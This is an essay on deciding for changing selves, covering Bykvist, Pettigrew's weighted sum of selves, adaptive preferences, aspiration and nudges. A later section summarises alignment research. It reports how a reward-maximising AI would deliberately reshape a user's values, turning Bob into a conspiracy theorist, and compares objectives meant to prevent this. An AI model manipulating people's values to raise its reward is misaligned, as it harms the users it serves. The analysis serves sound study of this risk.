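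People overestimated how much both transformative and ordinary events would affect their happiness, and by about the same amount. According to a conference poster on the study by Mathony and Messerli, the average error was 0.705 for transformative events and 0.696 for ordinary ones, measured roughly in standard deviations. The difference is far too small to matter by the standard used in the study.

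This is good evidence that transformative events don't make happiness unusually hard to predict. But the predictions were poor in both cases, so it won't reassure prospective parents much. A happiness score also leaves out what someone has come to care about. A new father might rate his happiness at six out of seven, as he did before, while caring much less about his career and much more about his daughter.

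### When the choice decides who you become

Even perfect predictions would leave a problem. Suppose a woman knows that if she marries, she will wish she were single, and that if she stays single, she will wish she were married. The philosopher Krister Bykvist discusses this case in *Prudence for Changing Selves* (2006) and *Well-Being and Changing Preferences* (2007). One version gives her these attitudes, where a positive number means that she favours a life, a negative number that she dislikes it, and zero that she is neutral:

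| | Married life | Single life |
|---|---|---|
| If she marries | −2 | 0 |
| If she stays single | 8 | 6 |

She can't simply go by the preferences she ends up with, because they depend on what she decides. To use them, she would have to know what she was going to do before she could work out what was best.

Bykvist proposes that she compare how she would feel about each life if she were living it. She would rate her life −2 if she were married and 6 if she were single, so the single life is better for her, even though she would think marriage better still while single. Her opinions about the life she doesn't lead are irrelevant because she wouldn't hold them if she were living it.

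The alternative is to have every possible self rate every life, then average the ratings for each life. But suppose a man would rate both monastic and ordinary life −20 if he became a monk, and 20 if he didn't. Each life averages zero, so this method counts them as equally good, although he would hate living as a monk and love living an ordinary life.

Following Bykvist's rule can mean going against a preference that both later selves share. In Pettigrew's example, you can take one pill and then eat lemon sorbet, or take another and then eat dark chocolate ice cream. The first pill makes you love the sorbet, and love the ice cream even more. The second makes you hate the sorbet, and hate the ice cream slightly less. Either way, you will prefer ice cream to sorbet, but the first option is clearly better because you will enjoy your dessert.

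The rule is less attractive when people's ideals are at stake. Bricker, in *Prudence* (1980), describes a prudent person as someone who acts to get what he wants and also, where possible, makes himself want what he gets. Bricker doesn't claim that this is rational. Someone who lived this way might avoid disappointment by giving up every ambition that was hard to achieve. Bykvist counts only attitudes that are rational, informed and autonomous, which rules out brainwashing but not a calm decision to aim lower. He also points out that an ideal isn't conditional on the person continuing to hold it. An honest woman wants to be honest in the future even if she has stopped caring about honesty by then. If she compares only how content she would be in each life, she ignores that wish.

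Bykvist simplifies the problem by assuming that a person's attitudes stay the same throughout each possible life. The nobleman therefore can't use Bykvist's rule to decide how to weigh his views at twenty-five against his views at fifty.

### A weighted sum of selves

Pettigrew treats a person's past, present and future selves as a group with different values. The present self decides on behalf of the group, as an official does for a limited term, and then hands over to the next one. The value of an option is

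V(option) = Σ wᵢ · Uᵢ(option)

where Uᵢ is the utility that self i gives to the option, and wᵢ is the weight of that self's opinion. The weights add up to 1. If a choice affects what someone will value, each option has its own set of future selves, and each of them judges only the life that option leads to. In this respect, Pettigrew agrees with Bykvist. But the present self gets a say as well.

Deborah is deciding whether to get pregnant now or in three months. She has a virus, and if she conceives now, her child will very probably develop an aggressive cancer at about forty. If she waits, there is no such risk. She knows that she will love whichever child she has so much that she wouldn't swap it for the other. She will therefore be equally glad of either choice, so her later feelings can't settle the matter. But she can decide based on her present preference for a healthy child, which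 is a reason to wait.

Arrow's theorem shows that no method of combining rankings can meet every condition we might want. Pettigrew combines utilities instead, for the simpler reason that rankings leave out how strongly each self prefers one option to another. Suppose three selves give option A utilities of 10, 4 and 7, and option B utilities of 1, 5 and 3. A has the higher average, at 7 against 3. Now suppose they give A utilities of 5, 1 and 6, and B utilities of 4, 10 and 4. The first and third still prefer A and the second still prefers B, but B has the higher average, at 6 against 4. A method that used only the rankings would have to treat the two cases alike.

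Pettigrew also keeps utilities separate from beliefs. Isaak and Jeremy both expect to prefer Silvio's to Thai Garden tonight, but for different reasons. Isaak would much prefer Thai Garden if it were serving chicken curry, but thinks there is only a 10% chance of that. Jeremy thinks there is a 90% chance, but would still slightly prefer Silvio's. If we average their beliefs and their utilities separately, Thai Garden scores 4 and Silvio's 2.5, even though both men prefer Silvio's. Pettigrew accepts such results because he thinks agreement can be superficial when people reach it for conflicting reasons. When the selves belong to one person, he uses only her current beliefs, as long as they are rational, because she may have no better information, whereas she can already take her future values into account.

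### Fernando's pension

Fernando's pension scheme will give 10% of his pension to charity if he signs a binding agreement today. He wants to sign, but he expects to regret it once he has retired. In the published version of Pettigrew's book, the retired Fernando would rather spend the money on portraits of himself and his pets. We can give the two selves these utilities:

| | Donate | Keep |
|---|---|---|
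| Present self | 10 | 2 |
| Retired self | 3 | 9 |

If the present self has weight w and the retired self has the rest, donating is worth 10w + 3(1 − w), and keeping the money is worth 2w + 9(1 − w). Donating wins if

3 + 7w > 9 − 7w

which means that w must be more than 3/7, or about 43%. With equal weights, Fernando should sign, because donating scores 6.5 and keeping the money scores 5.5.

If we double the retired self's utilities to 6 and 18, donating wins only if w is more than 0.6, and with equal weights it loses 8 to 10. But the retired Fernando's preferences haven't changed, and by von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, both pairs of utilities represent them equally well. So Fernando needs a way to measure both selves' utilities on the same scale before he can use the weighted sum.

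Pettigrew rejects several ways of doing this. One is to give each self's worst outcome a utility of 0 and its best a utility of 1. On that scale, a man who kept imagining worse tortures would keep raising the utility of a lemon ice cream, because it would be further from the bottom. The economist John Harsanyi suggested another way, which is to ask someone to imagine being various people in various situations and say which she would prefer. This works only if she can see things as her future self will, which Paul thinks is often impossible.

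Utilities belong to complete outcomes, so it is no easier to start from something a person has always liked to the same degree, such as chocolate ice cream. A complete outcome that includes ice cream also includes a job. Suppose Aneri is choosing between the police and conservation work. If she joins the police and comes to love the work, every outcome in which she is a police officer becomes more valuable to her, with or without ice cream.

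Pettigrew's own method compares changes in an outcome's value with differences in value between outcomes. Suppose someone now values one complete outcome at 5 and another at 3. After her values change, she judges that the second outcome's value to her has fallen by exactly the old difference between the two. She must then value it at 3 − 2 = 1. If she can make another judgement like this about a different outcome, the two judgements together fix her later scale.

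This relies heavily on her memory. In the Swedish experiment with the reversed questionnaires, many people did not notice that the answers they were shown were the opposite of those they had just given. They may be no better at recalling how strongly they wanted something ten years ago. Someone like Fernando must sign before his later self exists, so he also has to guess what that self would say.

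Aneri's choice requires even more information than Fernando's. Fernando will become the same retired man whatever he signs, so adding 100 to both of that man's utilities would make no difference to the choice. But Aneri's career affects who she becomes, so adding 100 only to the utilities of her future police self would make the police career look better. Comparing her options therefore requires her future selves to have a common zero point as well as a common unit. Bykvist's neutral attitude, which someone has towards a life they neither favour nor dislike, could provide the zero but not the unit.

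### How much each self should count

Equal weights reward people for adapting to bad circumstances. Suppose an activist in an oppressive society can either fight for reform or give up and learn to approve of the oppression. If she fights, her past, present and future selves will each value the result at 4. If she gives up, her past and present selves will value the result at 2, and her future self will value it at 10. The averages are 4 for fighting and about 4.7 for giving up, so with equal weights she should give up. Pettigrew finds results like this monstrous. He thinks that even in harmless cases, we would accuse someone who changed her values so readily of selling out.

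He therefore suggests giving more weight to selves whose values are closer to the present self's, at least on matters relevant to the decision. Aneri's past and present selves might value the police career at 2 and conservation at 6, while her future police self would value the police career at 18. If she stays in conservation, she will still value it at 6. She should join the police only if her future police self gets a weight above 1/4, which is less likely the further that self's values are from her present ones.

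Following Parfit, Pettigrew also allows people to give less weight to distant selves because they share fewer memories and beliefs with those selves. He thinks people may owe something to past selves who made sacrifices for them, and that they owe their future selves some weight because the decision will affect those selves. These duties don't settle the exact weights, so two people in Aneri's position could reasonably choose different weights and different careers.

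According to Pettigrew, weighting by closeness also stops Fernando's retired self from winning just by being fanatical. The more the retired self wants portraits, the further his values are from Fernando's present ones, and the less weight they get. But that weight must fall towards zero fast enough to offset his stronger preference. Fernando's present self prefers donating by 8 points. If the retired self prefers portraits by 6, he wins with any weight above 4/7. If he prefers them by 80, he wins with any weight above 1/11. A rule that never took his weight below 10% would therefore let him win if his preference were strong enough.

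The philosopher Susanne Burri describes the reverse case in her *Review of Richard Pettigrew's Choosing for Changing Selves* (2022). Fernanda would like to spend 10% of her retirement savings on quirky portraits, but she knows that when she retires she will want to give the money to charity. If values count for more the closer they are to her present ones, she should commit herself to buying the portraits. Burri thinks it at least reasonable to say that Fernanda's later values are morally better and should count for more.

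Burri admits that Pettigrew can accommodate this, because he never claims to have listed every consideration that bears on the weights and so can add the moral quality of a self's values. She complains that the theory then gives Fernanda little help with her decision, although Burri doubts that any decision theory could do much better. Almost any choice Fernanda makes will maximise the weighted sum for some set of weights, so she can't use the sum to decide until she has chosen the weights for other reasons.

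The objection seems right. Suppose Fernanda's present self values portraits at 10 and charity at 2, and her retired self values them at 3 and 9. Portraits win if her present self's weight is more than 3/7, and Fernando should give his money away under the same condition. The formula uses only how strongly each self wants each option, so to treat Fernando and Fernanda differently, somebody has to judge that charity is better to want than portraits of one's pets.

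## Separating acceptable from unacceptable value change

Suppose Fernanda retires and gives her savings to charity, as she expected, but because a fundraiser has been slipping a drug into her coffee. Her values are as generous as they would have been anyway, yet something has gone wrong. A rule of change doesn't help us see what, because it can describe brainwashing as easily as growing up. We also need a test that separates legitimate value change, which other people should respect, from change caused by manipulation, damage or deprivation.

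### Four changes and four tests

Here are four changes to try the tests on:

- **The fox.** A hungry fox sees ripe grapes on a high vine, finds that he can't reach them, and stops wanting them.
- **The student.** A student finds classical music dull and would rather keep her evenings free. She suspects that she is missing something, so she takes a course, and ends up loving it.
- **The addict.** A man tries heroin at a party and becomes addicted. He now wants the drug and is content to want it.
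- **The cyclist.** A woman spends her free time painting. A bicycle company pays her video app to show her more and more cycling, and within a year she has dropped painting for cycling. She is glad that she cycles, but furious when she learns what the app did.

Most people would accept the student's change and reject the addict's and the cyclist's. Philosophers disagree about the fox, though many find his change suspicious.

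| Test | Fox | Student | Addict | Cyclist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval beforehand, by the old values | No | No | No | No |
| Approval afterwards, by the new values | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Approval of the process, once the person understands it | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Quality of what the person now values | Harmless | Good | Bad | Good |

Requiring approval beforehand rules out all four changes, including the student's. The fox wanted grapes, not to stop wanting them, and the student preferred her free evenings to concerts. Requiring approval afterwards allows all four, because each change is then judged by the new values. *Autonomy for Changing Selves* (Pettigrew, 2021) raises the same problem for theories on which people are autonomous if they endorse their own preferences on reflection. If they must endorse the preferences while they have them, the addict counts as autonomous.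 If they must endorse them earlier, many people who have been through a transformative experience do not. Asking which preferences they would prefer to have doesn't help, since those higher-order preferences often change too.

Asking whether the person approves of the process that changed their values works better. The fox would have to admit that he stopped wanting the grapes only because they were too high. But the addict knows exactly what heroin did to him and doesn't mind. The cyclist's anger at the app is also less reliable than it looks. Pettigrew imagines a government that uses subliminal messages and emotional blackmail to get a man to adopt a child he doesn't want. The man comes to love the child so much that he is happy about the government's methods when he finds out. If the app had made the cyclist love cycling a little more, she might have forgiven it too, so a manipulator could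 pass this test by changing the person's values more thoroughly.

Judging the quality of the new values gives the right answer about music and heroin, but it wrongly accepts the changes involving cycling and going without grapes, because there is nothing wrong with either. If we required a change to pass on both process and quality, only the student's would pass. But somebody would have to decide what is worth valuing, and the test would still accept changes made by a thorough manipulator who chose good values to instil.

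### The debate about the fox

In *Sour grapes*, the philosopher Jon Elster (1983) asks why a society should aim to satisfy people's wants when those wants may depend on what it has made available. If somebody barred the fox in the fable from the grapes, a utilitarian who counted only satisfied wants would find no loss, since the fox thinks they are sour anyway. But he thinks so only because he expects to go without them. Elster calls a preference formed this way an adaptive preference.

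The fable of the fox and the grapes is ambiguous. If the fox falsely believes that the grapes are sour, his new preference is derived from that belief, and tasting one grape could correct it. If he has really lost his taste for grapes, he isn't mistaken about anything, and his case is harder to judge.

Elster objects to the process. The fox's preference changed behind his back, as a reaction to what he couldn't have. Elster contrasts this with character planning, in which people notice the limits on their options and deliberately shape their wants to fit. A pianist who injures her hand might set out to love conducting, for instance. Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, finds three ways of drawing this line in Elster's work and rejects them all:

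- Adaptation is purely causal. But planning presumably has causes too.
- Adaptation is unconscious. But people usually come to want food or sleep unconsciously, and nobody thinks that this undermines their autonomy.
- Drives shape adaptive preferences, while preferences about preferences shape planned ones. But Marilyn Friedman describes a wife whose upbringing has taught her to want to be obedient, and who doesn't want to wash the dishes. If her wish to be obedient silently removes her reluctance, a preference about preferences has done the shaping, and she seems less autonomous for it.

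Colburn's answer is that adaptation depends on covert influence, an explanation that the person necessarily doesn't know about. The fox can't go on thinking that the grapes are sour once he recognises that he thinks so only because they are out of reach, whereas the pianist can know exactly why she took up conducting and still carry on. This test is better than checking whether the person happens to know the origin of a preference, because it depends on whether the preference could survive that knowledge. It still doesn't exclude the addict's desire for heroin, because heroin is just as addictive for people who understand its effects.

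In *Sour grapes and character planning*, Bovens (1992) proposes a formal condition instead. He argues that character planning leaves a person with coherent preferences and sour grapes does not. On this view, the fox's preferences are incoherent because he disparages these particular grapes while still liking ripe grapes in general. A modeller could check for this incoherence without deciding whether grapes are good. But a fox who stopped liking grapes altogether for the same reason would have coherent preferences, and his change seems no better.

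Elster's definition is also narrow, covering only an unconscious reaction to the discomfort of wanting something unattainable, as *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* explains. Writers on the capability approach, which judges how well people's lives go by what they are able to do and be, also worry about people who are more satisfied than their circumstances warrant. Martha Nussbaum is concerned with women who have lived with violence, poor food or unequal pay for so long that they no longer object. She rejects the view that all existing preferences should count equally in politics, and starts from a list of things everyone should be able to have, including bodily health, safety from assault and a say in government.

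Nussbaum's list of central capabilities explains why people worry when a woman gives up hope of not being hit, but not when a man gives up hope of playing professional football. Elster's account does not explain the difference, since both may have adapted in the same unconscious way. The list also allows for unusual choices, because it covers what people are able to do. A monk who fasts has lost none of the capabilities on it, since he could still eat. But anyone who uses the list has to justify its contents, and cannot do so from facts about a woman's preferences.

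Some philosophers reply that adapting preferences to circumstances is often reasonable. People fit their careers to their talents and their tastes to the local food, for example. Others doubt that the women in Nussbaum's examples have adapted at all. If a woman stays with a violent husband because she would otherwise be homeless, her choice is better evidence of her options than of her values. She prefers his house to the street, but that doesn't mean she prefers it to safety.

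The most uncomfortable reply is that calling someone's preferences deformed is disrespectful, because it treats her as unable to judge her own life, and the people most likely to be told this are those whom others already ignore. This is a good reason not to overrule her, but it doesn't make her contentment proof that she has been treated fairly. An employer can offer a woman equal pay without first deciding whether she really minds the lower wage, and if she accepts, nobody has had to call her old preference deformed. But if she refuses after years of being told she deserves less, people can still disagree about whether her preference is deformed.

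### Wanting to want something

The student's old values do not favour her change, but she isn't simply acting against them either. The philosopher Agnes Callard calls people like her aspirants. *Proleptic Reasons* (Callard, 2016) uses the example of learning to appreciate classical music. The learner wants to improve because she knows that she doesn't yet grasp the music's value properly. She acts on a proleptic reason, a reason to pursue something before she can fully see what is good about it. Callard's 2018 book *Aspiration* describes two sides to such reasons. One side appeals to the person as she is now. For example, the student may like the lecturer or envy a friend's enthusiasm. Only the person she becomes will fully see the other side.

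Standard decision theory has trouble modelling her because it judges options by her preferences at one moment. If a modeller assumes that she wants a good mark, then she should stop listening once the mark is safe. A better model treats her as unsure how much music is worth, just as Effie was unsure how much a soldier's life was worth. If the student thinks there is a reasonable chance that music is worth far more than a free evening, she should enrol.

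That explains why she signs up, but not what she does next. She replays a quartet because she feels she has missed something, and worries that she enjoys only the loud parts. She is measuring herself by a standard she doesn't yet have. A rule of change could describe her liking for music growing week by week, but it would describe someone drifting into a habit in the same way.

*The Problem of Self-Creation*, a chapter of Callard (2018), argues against two more familiar accounts of how people change themselves. On one account, people change by approving or disapproving of parts of themselves. But the student can judge herself only by the values she already has. She may work out from her other values that she ought to love music and still be as bored by it as before.

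According to the other account, people work towards what their present values give them reason to want, like someone who values health and joins a gym hoping to come to enjoy exercise. Callard adapts a dilemma from the philosopher Galen Strawson to show that this can't explain how people acquire new values. If the new value follows from the old ones, it isn't really new, and if it doesn't, the person didn't bring it about themselves.

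Callard's solution is to give the later self the authority. The student's efforts succeed or fail by the standards of the music lover she is trying to become. Her present desires still cause what she does, so the future doesn't have to cause the past. In *Liberal education and the possibility of valuational progress*, Callard distinguishes this kind of progress from living up to values one already has, and treats a liberal arts education as a model case.

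This account explains why requiring approval beforehand is too strict. It also excludes the fox, the addict and the cyclist, since none of them was trying to learn to value anything. Callard grants that parents, teachers and lovers often help, but thinks they usually can't bring about such a change unless the person takes part.

Taking part in changing one's own values isn't enough to make the change acceptable, however. A recruit to a violent gang may find cruelty distasteful, admire the older members, and work hard to see cruelty as they do. Like the music student, he measures himself by the standards of the person he is trying to become. Callard describes aspiration as a way of learning values. To say that the student is learning while the recruit is being corrupted, we have to judge that music is worth loving and cruelty isn't.

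### Nudges that change the judge

Governments face a practical version of this problem when they use nudges. The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein define a nudge as a change in how a choice is presented that doesn't remove any options. For example, a cafeteria might list salad first because people tend to pick whatever comes first. Thaler and Sunstein hold that a nudge is legitimate if the people it affects would judge themselves better off afterwards if they had all the relevant evidence and were free from bias.

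Paul and Sunstein noticed that this test can fail when a nudge changes people's values. Pettigrew (2022), in *Nudging for changing selves*, gives the example of a man who prefers to stay child-free. The government nudges him to adopt, and he comes to love the child and is glad of the nudge. The nudge therefore passes the test, even though it pushed him towards something he didn't want and changed his values in the process.

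The obvious repair is to require approval both before and after. Pettigrew shows that this fails too, using a different man who would always rather be a parent than not, but whose life would seem much worse to him if he became one. These are his illustrative numbers:

| | Child-free life | Parenthood |
|---|---|---|
| Happy parent, before | 12 | 8 |
| Happy parent, after adopting | 4 | 128 |
| Unhappy parent, before | 120 | 128 |
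| Unhappy parent, after adopting | 8 | 12 |

Either man keeps his earlier values if he doesn't adopt. The unhappy parent prefers parenthood both before and after adopting, so a nudge to adopt passes the repaired test, even though it would take him from a life he values at 120 to one he values at 12.

Pettigrew's own test uses his weighted sum of selves. A nudge is legitimate if the sum favours it both before and after. Suppose each man's present self gets three quarters of the weight and his future self gets the rest. For the unhappy parent, adopting is worth

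¾ × 128 + ¼ × 12 = 99

which is less than the 120 for staying child-free, so the government shouldn't nudge him. For the happy parent, adopting is worth

¾ × 8 + ¼ × 128 = 38

which beats 12, so the government may.

That last result is awkward because Pettigrew began by treating this nudge as a clear case of overreach. With his numbers, the nudge is legitimate when judged beforehand if the future self has more than one thirtieth of the weight. He could answer that a man who gives his future self real weight has a reason to adopt. But the calculation would give the same result whether the government sent the man a leaflet or blackmailed him, unless his utilities also reflected how he wanted to be persuaded.

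Setting the weights requires further judgements. Pettigrew lets people give no weight to a self whose values they find morally abhorrent. Many people have never settled their weights, and he would allow the government to nudge them only if there were strong evidence of how they would set those weights. Otherwise the government would be shaping its citizens' ends, which he thinks is wrong for the same reason that party propaganda in schools is wrong.

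Even the requirement to remove bias is contentious. Suppose someone pays £140 a month into a pension and an official wants to nudge her to pay £200. She refuses because she cares much less about her retired self. If that attitude is a bias, the official should consider what she would want without it, and she would then approve of the nudge. But if it is reasonable, the official has no bias to remove, and she would still refuse. Pettigrew thinks officials should nearly always judge this by the citizen's own view of what is rational.

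### When software does the influencing

Nora Ammann's value change problem starts from the claim that human values are malleable. In *Premise one*, Ammann (2023) argues that people meet situations they had never imagined, so they can't already have values about all of them. Sometimes a new value replaces an old one, as when someone stops eating meat because she comes to think animals matter morally. Sometimes it joins the old ones. An old value can also become more refined, as when someone who took honesty to mean not saying false things comes to think it also forbids misleading people with true ones. Ammann then argues that some changes are legitimate and others aren't, and that AI systems can increasingly cause both kinds, so their designers have to care about the difference.

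Ammann argues that the legitimacy of a value change depends on how it came about, not on what the person ends up valuing. In one example, a man suspects that jazz is worth appreciating and listens for weeks until he loves it. In another, a woman comes to love jazz because a cult uses drugs and psychological pressure on her. Both end up loving jazz, but only the man directed the change and could have stopped at any point. Ammann is less sure about a third person, who comes to love jazz after a recommendation system repeatedly shows them videos of it.

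This test has a major advantage over asking people whether they approve of the process. Whether someone could have stopped is a fact about what happened, so a manipulator can't change the answer by making her grateful. The test rules out the addict's change and puts the cyclist's somewhere in the middle, since she could have closed the app but didn't know she was being steered. But it is demanding enough to count against becoming a parent, because new parents can't change their minds halfway. It also counts against entering a locked clinic to beat an addiction, even though the patient gives up the power to stop because she wants to change. Ammann accepts that the test would also forbid pressing a button that made everyone in the world peaceful.

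Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, put the problem into mathematics. Their model extends the standard one for an AI that acts step by step to collect reward. At each step t there is a situation s, an action a, and a cognitive state θ, which covers everything that affects how the person evaluates things. The action can change both the situation and θ. Each θ has its own reward function, so a designer has to decide which one should judge each step. If the person's state at the time does the judging, the AI maximises

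Σ R_θₜ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁)

Carroll and colleagues' main example is Bob, whom an AI can turn into a conspiracy theorist by showing him conspiracy videos. The first video is worth −100 to him. After that he likes them, and each is worth 100. If doing nothing is worth 0, three videos come to

−100 + 100 + 100 = 100

so the AI should convert him. They also prove a more general result for simple cases with two cognitive states, in which the change is permanent. If the person's average reward after the change would be higher than it could ever be without it, then an AI that plans far enough ahead will cause the change.

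They compare eight objectives:

| Objective | Who judges | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time | The person at each moment | The AI converts Bob |
| Final | The person at the end | The AI converts Bob even if it has only one step |
| Initial | The person at the start | If Bob starts out as a conspiracy theorist, the AI keeps him one |
| Natural shifts | The person as they would have been at each moment without the AI | The AI can't help people to improve on how they would have developed anyway |
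| Constrained real-time | The person at each moment, but the AI must not alter how they develop | Often the AI may do nothing |
| Myopic | The person at each moment, with the AI looking one step ahead | The AI serves clickbait that later costs it the person's trust |
| Privileged | One state that the designer considers correct | Someone has to choose that state |
| ParetoUD | Every state the person could be in | Often the AI may do nothing |

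Letting the initial self judge doesn't even stop the AI from changing people. In an example adapted from Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life. An AI that serves his initial ambition pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, even though each step is worth −10 by his new values.

Carroll and colleagues' own proposal, ParetoUD, allows a policy only if it scores at least as well as doing nothing under every reward function the person could have. It then excludes any policy that could be improved under one of those reward functions without scoring worse under another. This protects Bob completely, but it would also stop an AI tutor from teaching our student music, because free evenings rank higher under her old values.

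They conclude that every objective either risks undesirable influence or is too cautious to be practical. The examples are tiny, so they show that each objective can fail, but not how often it would. Better data wouldn't remove the difficulty, though, because the model already assumes that the designer knows all of the person's possible reward functions and how they change. Counting θ as part of the situation wouldn't remove it either, because that gives the designer one fixed rule of change but still leaves open whose ranking should be used to judge the results.

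The comparison also repeats much of the fox table. The initial objective is approval beforehand, the final objective is approval afterwards, and the privileged objective is a judgement of quality. Carroll and colleagues point out that changing the story can change our verdict while the mathematics stays the same. If we replace Bob's conspiracy videos with music lessons that he hates at first and later loves, many people will now want the AI to go ahead, even though all the numbers can stay the same. We therefore can't tell from the numbers alone which changes are acceptable.

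### Conditions on the path

Kanwal and Tran think that ParetoUD shows what happens when designers try to avoid judging changes. Doing nothing always passes, so an AI that follows it would often do nothing. They let the system pursue its best estimate of the person's well-being, but only along paths that meet five conditions:

1. **Inner coherence.** The system keeps conflict between the person's short-term wants, goals, commitments and values below a set limit.
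2. **Reflective endorsement.** At the end, the person isn't too dissatisfied with the path.
3. **Bounded influence.** The person's preferences stay close to where they would have been under some baseline.
4. **Epistemic integrity.** The system doesn't add to the factual errors on which preferences depend.
5. **Empowerment.** When the system is unsure what the person wants, it keeps their options open.

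Inner coherence is formal in that a program could check it without knowing whether the person had come to love music or heroin. This is also a weakness, because the check could favour a contented cult member, who might have no inner conflict, over a student learning to love music. Callard thinks that an aspirant is torn between the outlook she has and the one she wants, so the student would build up conflict throughout her course.

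Reflective endorsement is still a form of approval afterwards, because the person judging the change already has the changed values. The willing addict could endorse the addiction on reflection. Modelling more careful reflection might help, but the designer would have to define what counts as careful.

Bounded influence requires the designer to measure, at each step, how far the average preference state the system would produce is from the average under the baseline. Kanwal and Tran limit both the sum of these gaps and the size of each one. They intend the limit on each gap to control the speed of change, but it doesn't, because the formula measures distance from the baseline and not from the previous step. With a limit of 0.5 on each gap, a system could open a gap of 0.4 overnight but couldn't let one grow to 0.6 over twenty years.

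A measure based on averages can also miss a system's influence. If a system were equally likely to push someone towards either of two opposite extremes, the average might not change. Carroll and colleagues avoid this by comparing the probabilities of all the ways a person's reward function might develop.

Both mistakes are easy to correct, but choosing a baseline is harder. If the baseline is what would happen without the system, a program that succeeded in helping the addict stop wanting heroin would use up its allowance. Kanwal and Tran admit that this baseline is inadequate for addiction, discrimination and violence, where people left alone may stay in a harmful pattern.

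The epistemic integrity condition depends less on value judgements. It would stop a system from encouraging the fox's belief that the grapes are sour, which evidence can confirm or refute. Kanwal and Tran restrict the condition to factual errors and exclude moral disagreements, so it does not apply if the fox knows that the grapes are sweet and has simply stopped liking them.

Empowerment is less neutral than it seems, because somebody has to decide which options matter. A music course takes up a hundred of a student's free evenings and lets her enjoy concerts for the rest of her life. We can say she has gained options overall only if we count being able to enjoy concerts as worth more than the evenings.

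Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that the limits, the distance measure and the baseline involve value judgements, and they suggest that for an educational system a human tutor may be the right baseline. An AI could then teach the student music, provided it changed her about as much as a good teacher would. The bicycle company could not argue that its app was acceptable because it had changed the cyclist no more than a good teacher could have. But we compare the music AI with a teacher, and not the bicycle app, only because we already think that teaching music is an acceptable way to change someone and secretly selling bicycles is not.

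## Modelling what people would value on reflection

The willing addict is content to want heroin, and the student would rather keep her evenings free than learn to love music. Perhaps neither would feel that way after enough careful thought. If a modeller could work out what people would value on reflection, she might get a consistent target that doesn't change whenever they change their minds. But she has to define reflection and check whether it leads to only one result.

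### Desires about desires

In 1971 the philosopher Harry Frankfurt compared three drug addicts. One hates his craving and wants it gone. Another likes being addicted and would try to revive the craving if it faded. The third takes the drug without caring which of his desires he acts on. All three want the drug, which is a first-order desire. They differ in their second-order desires, which are desires about what to desire.

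Frankfurt was most interested in people's desires about which of their desires to act on. He imagined a doctor who treats addicts and would like to feel their craving, in order to understand them, but does not want to act on it by taking the drug.

Frankfurt was writing about free will, but his distinction suggests a simple model of reflection, in which we delete the desires a person doesn't want to act on and treat the rest as her values. This gives the right answer for the addict who hates his craving.

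Gary Watson objected in 1975 that second-order desires are only more desires, so it isn't clear why they should override first-order ones. Suppose a man's church has taught him that it is shameful to love other men. He may want to be rid of his love for his partner, but the love seems at least as much his own as the shame. Carlsmith (2021) raises the same problem in *On the limits of idealized values* with the example of Harriet, who wants a colleague to suffer but wishes she didn't. Most of us would side with Harriet's wish, but if we do so because it is kinder, we are relying on our own values, not on the fact that the wish is a second-order desire.

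Second-order desires can also conflict. A woman may want to be more ambitious and also want to be content with a quiet life. A third-order desire might settle the matter, but she may not have one, or she may have two that conflict. Frankfurt answered that she can end the series by committing herself wholeheartedly to one desire, with no wish to reconsider. People often do stop this way, but she may have stopped because she was tired, or because somebody trained her not to question her desires. And if she is wholeheartedly ambitious at twenty and wholeheartedly content at fifty, the model gives a different answer at each age.

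### Ideal advisors

We could instead ask what someone would want if she knew more. David Lewis combined this idea with Frankfurt's in 1989. He defined valuing something as wanting to want it, and held that something is a value if we would be disposed to value it under ideal conditions. Those conditions include imagining it as fully as possible.

Peter Railton's 1986 version uses an advisor. Lonnie is travelling abroad and feels ill. He craves milk, but he is dehydrated, and milk would make him worse. Railton imagines Lonnie-Plus, who reasons perfectly and has complete information about Lonnie's body and circumstances. Lonnie-Plus would want Lonnie to want clear fluids, so clear fluids are in Lonnie's interest.

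The advisor's wishes for the actual person matter, not his wishes for himself. Lonnie may need a guidebook even though Lonnie-Plus has no use for one. Michael Smith, who defended a similar theory of reasons in the 1990s, illustrated this with a squash player who has just lost badly and is furious. A perfectly rational player would walk over and shake the winner's hand. If the real player tried this, he would hit the winner with his racket, so his rational self would advise him to leave the court.

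Lonnie and the squash player are easy cases because they are mistaken only about means. Lonnie already wants to feel better and only needs to learn how. Carlsmith suspects that much of the appeal of ideal advisors comes from cases like these. People usually need advice about their ends too, and an advisor who compares whole careers or lives has a much harder job.

David Sobel argued in 1994 that nobody could be the fully informed advisor this approach requires. To compare the lives a woman might lead, her advisor has to know what each would be like for her. Reports aren't enough, just as a physics book couldn't teach someone who has never seen red what it looks like. If the advisor lives the lives one after another, the earlier ones change how she experiences the later ones. For example, she can fall in love for the first time only once. Some lives also depend on not knowing the alternatives,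 such as the life of a villager who has never imagined living elsewhere. Perhaps the advisor could forget each life before starting the next, then recover all the memories at once. But her comparison would still depend on her outlook, and a nun and a racing driver with the same memories might compare the lives differently.

Connie Rosati added in 1995 that people experience their lives through their own characters. Someone able to appreciate every life the woman might lead would need a very different character from hers, and it isn't obvious why the woman should take that person's advice. Sobel similarly worried that a perfectly informed advisor might see our ordinary lives as we would see life after severe brain damage, and conclude that we would be better off dead.

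A friend who has worked in both law and music can help a graduate without having lived every possible life, so these objections don't affect modest advice. But they do count against defining a person's values as whatever a fully informed version of her would want. Carlsmith illustrates this with "galaxy Joe", a version of himself with a galaxy-sized brain. Galaxy Joe's ideal world consists of light bouncing between tiny mirrors, which compute something no human could understand. Galaxy Joe warns that creating happy puppies instead would be a terrible mistake. By hypothesis, Carlsmith would agree if he went through the process that produced galaxy Joe. But he can't tell whether galaxy Joe has seen something precious or has just become an alien.

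### Reflective equilibrium

In a less ambitious approach, a person starts with her own judgements and looks for principles that cover them. Where the two clash, she changes one or the other, and she keeps going until they agree. Beisbart and Brun (2024) write in *Is there a defensible conception of reflective equilibrium?* that Nelson Goodman first proposed this method to justify rules of inference. John Rawls later used it in ethics and named it reflective equilibrium.

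The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* explains that, for Rawls, people can have considered judgements at every level of generality, not only about particular cases. These judgements are the views people actually hold, while principles are candidates for representing those views.

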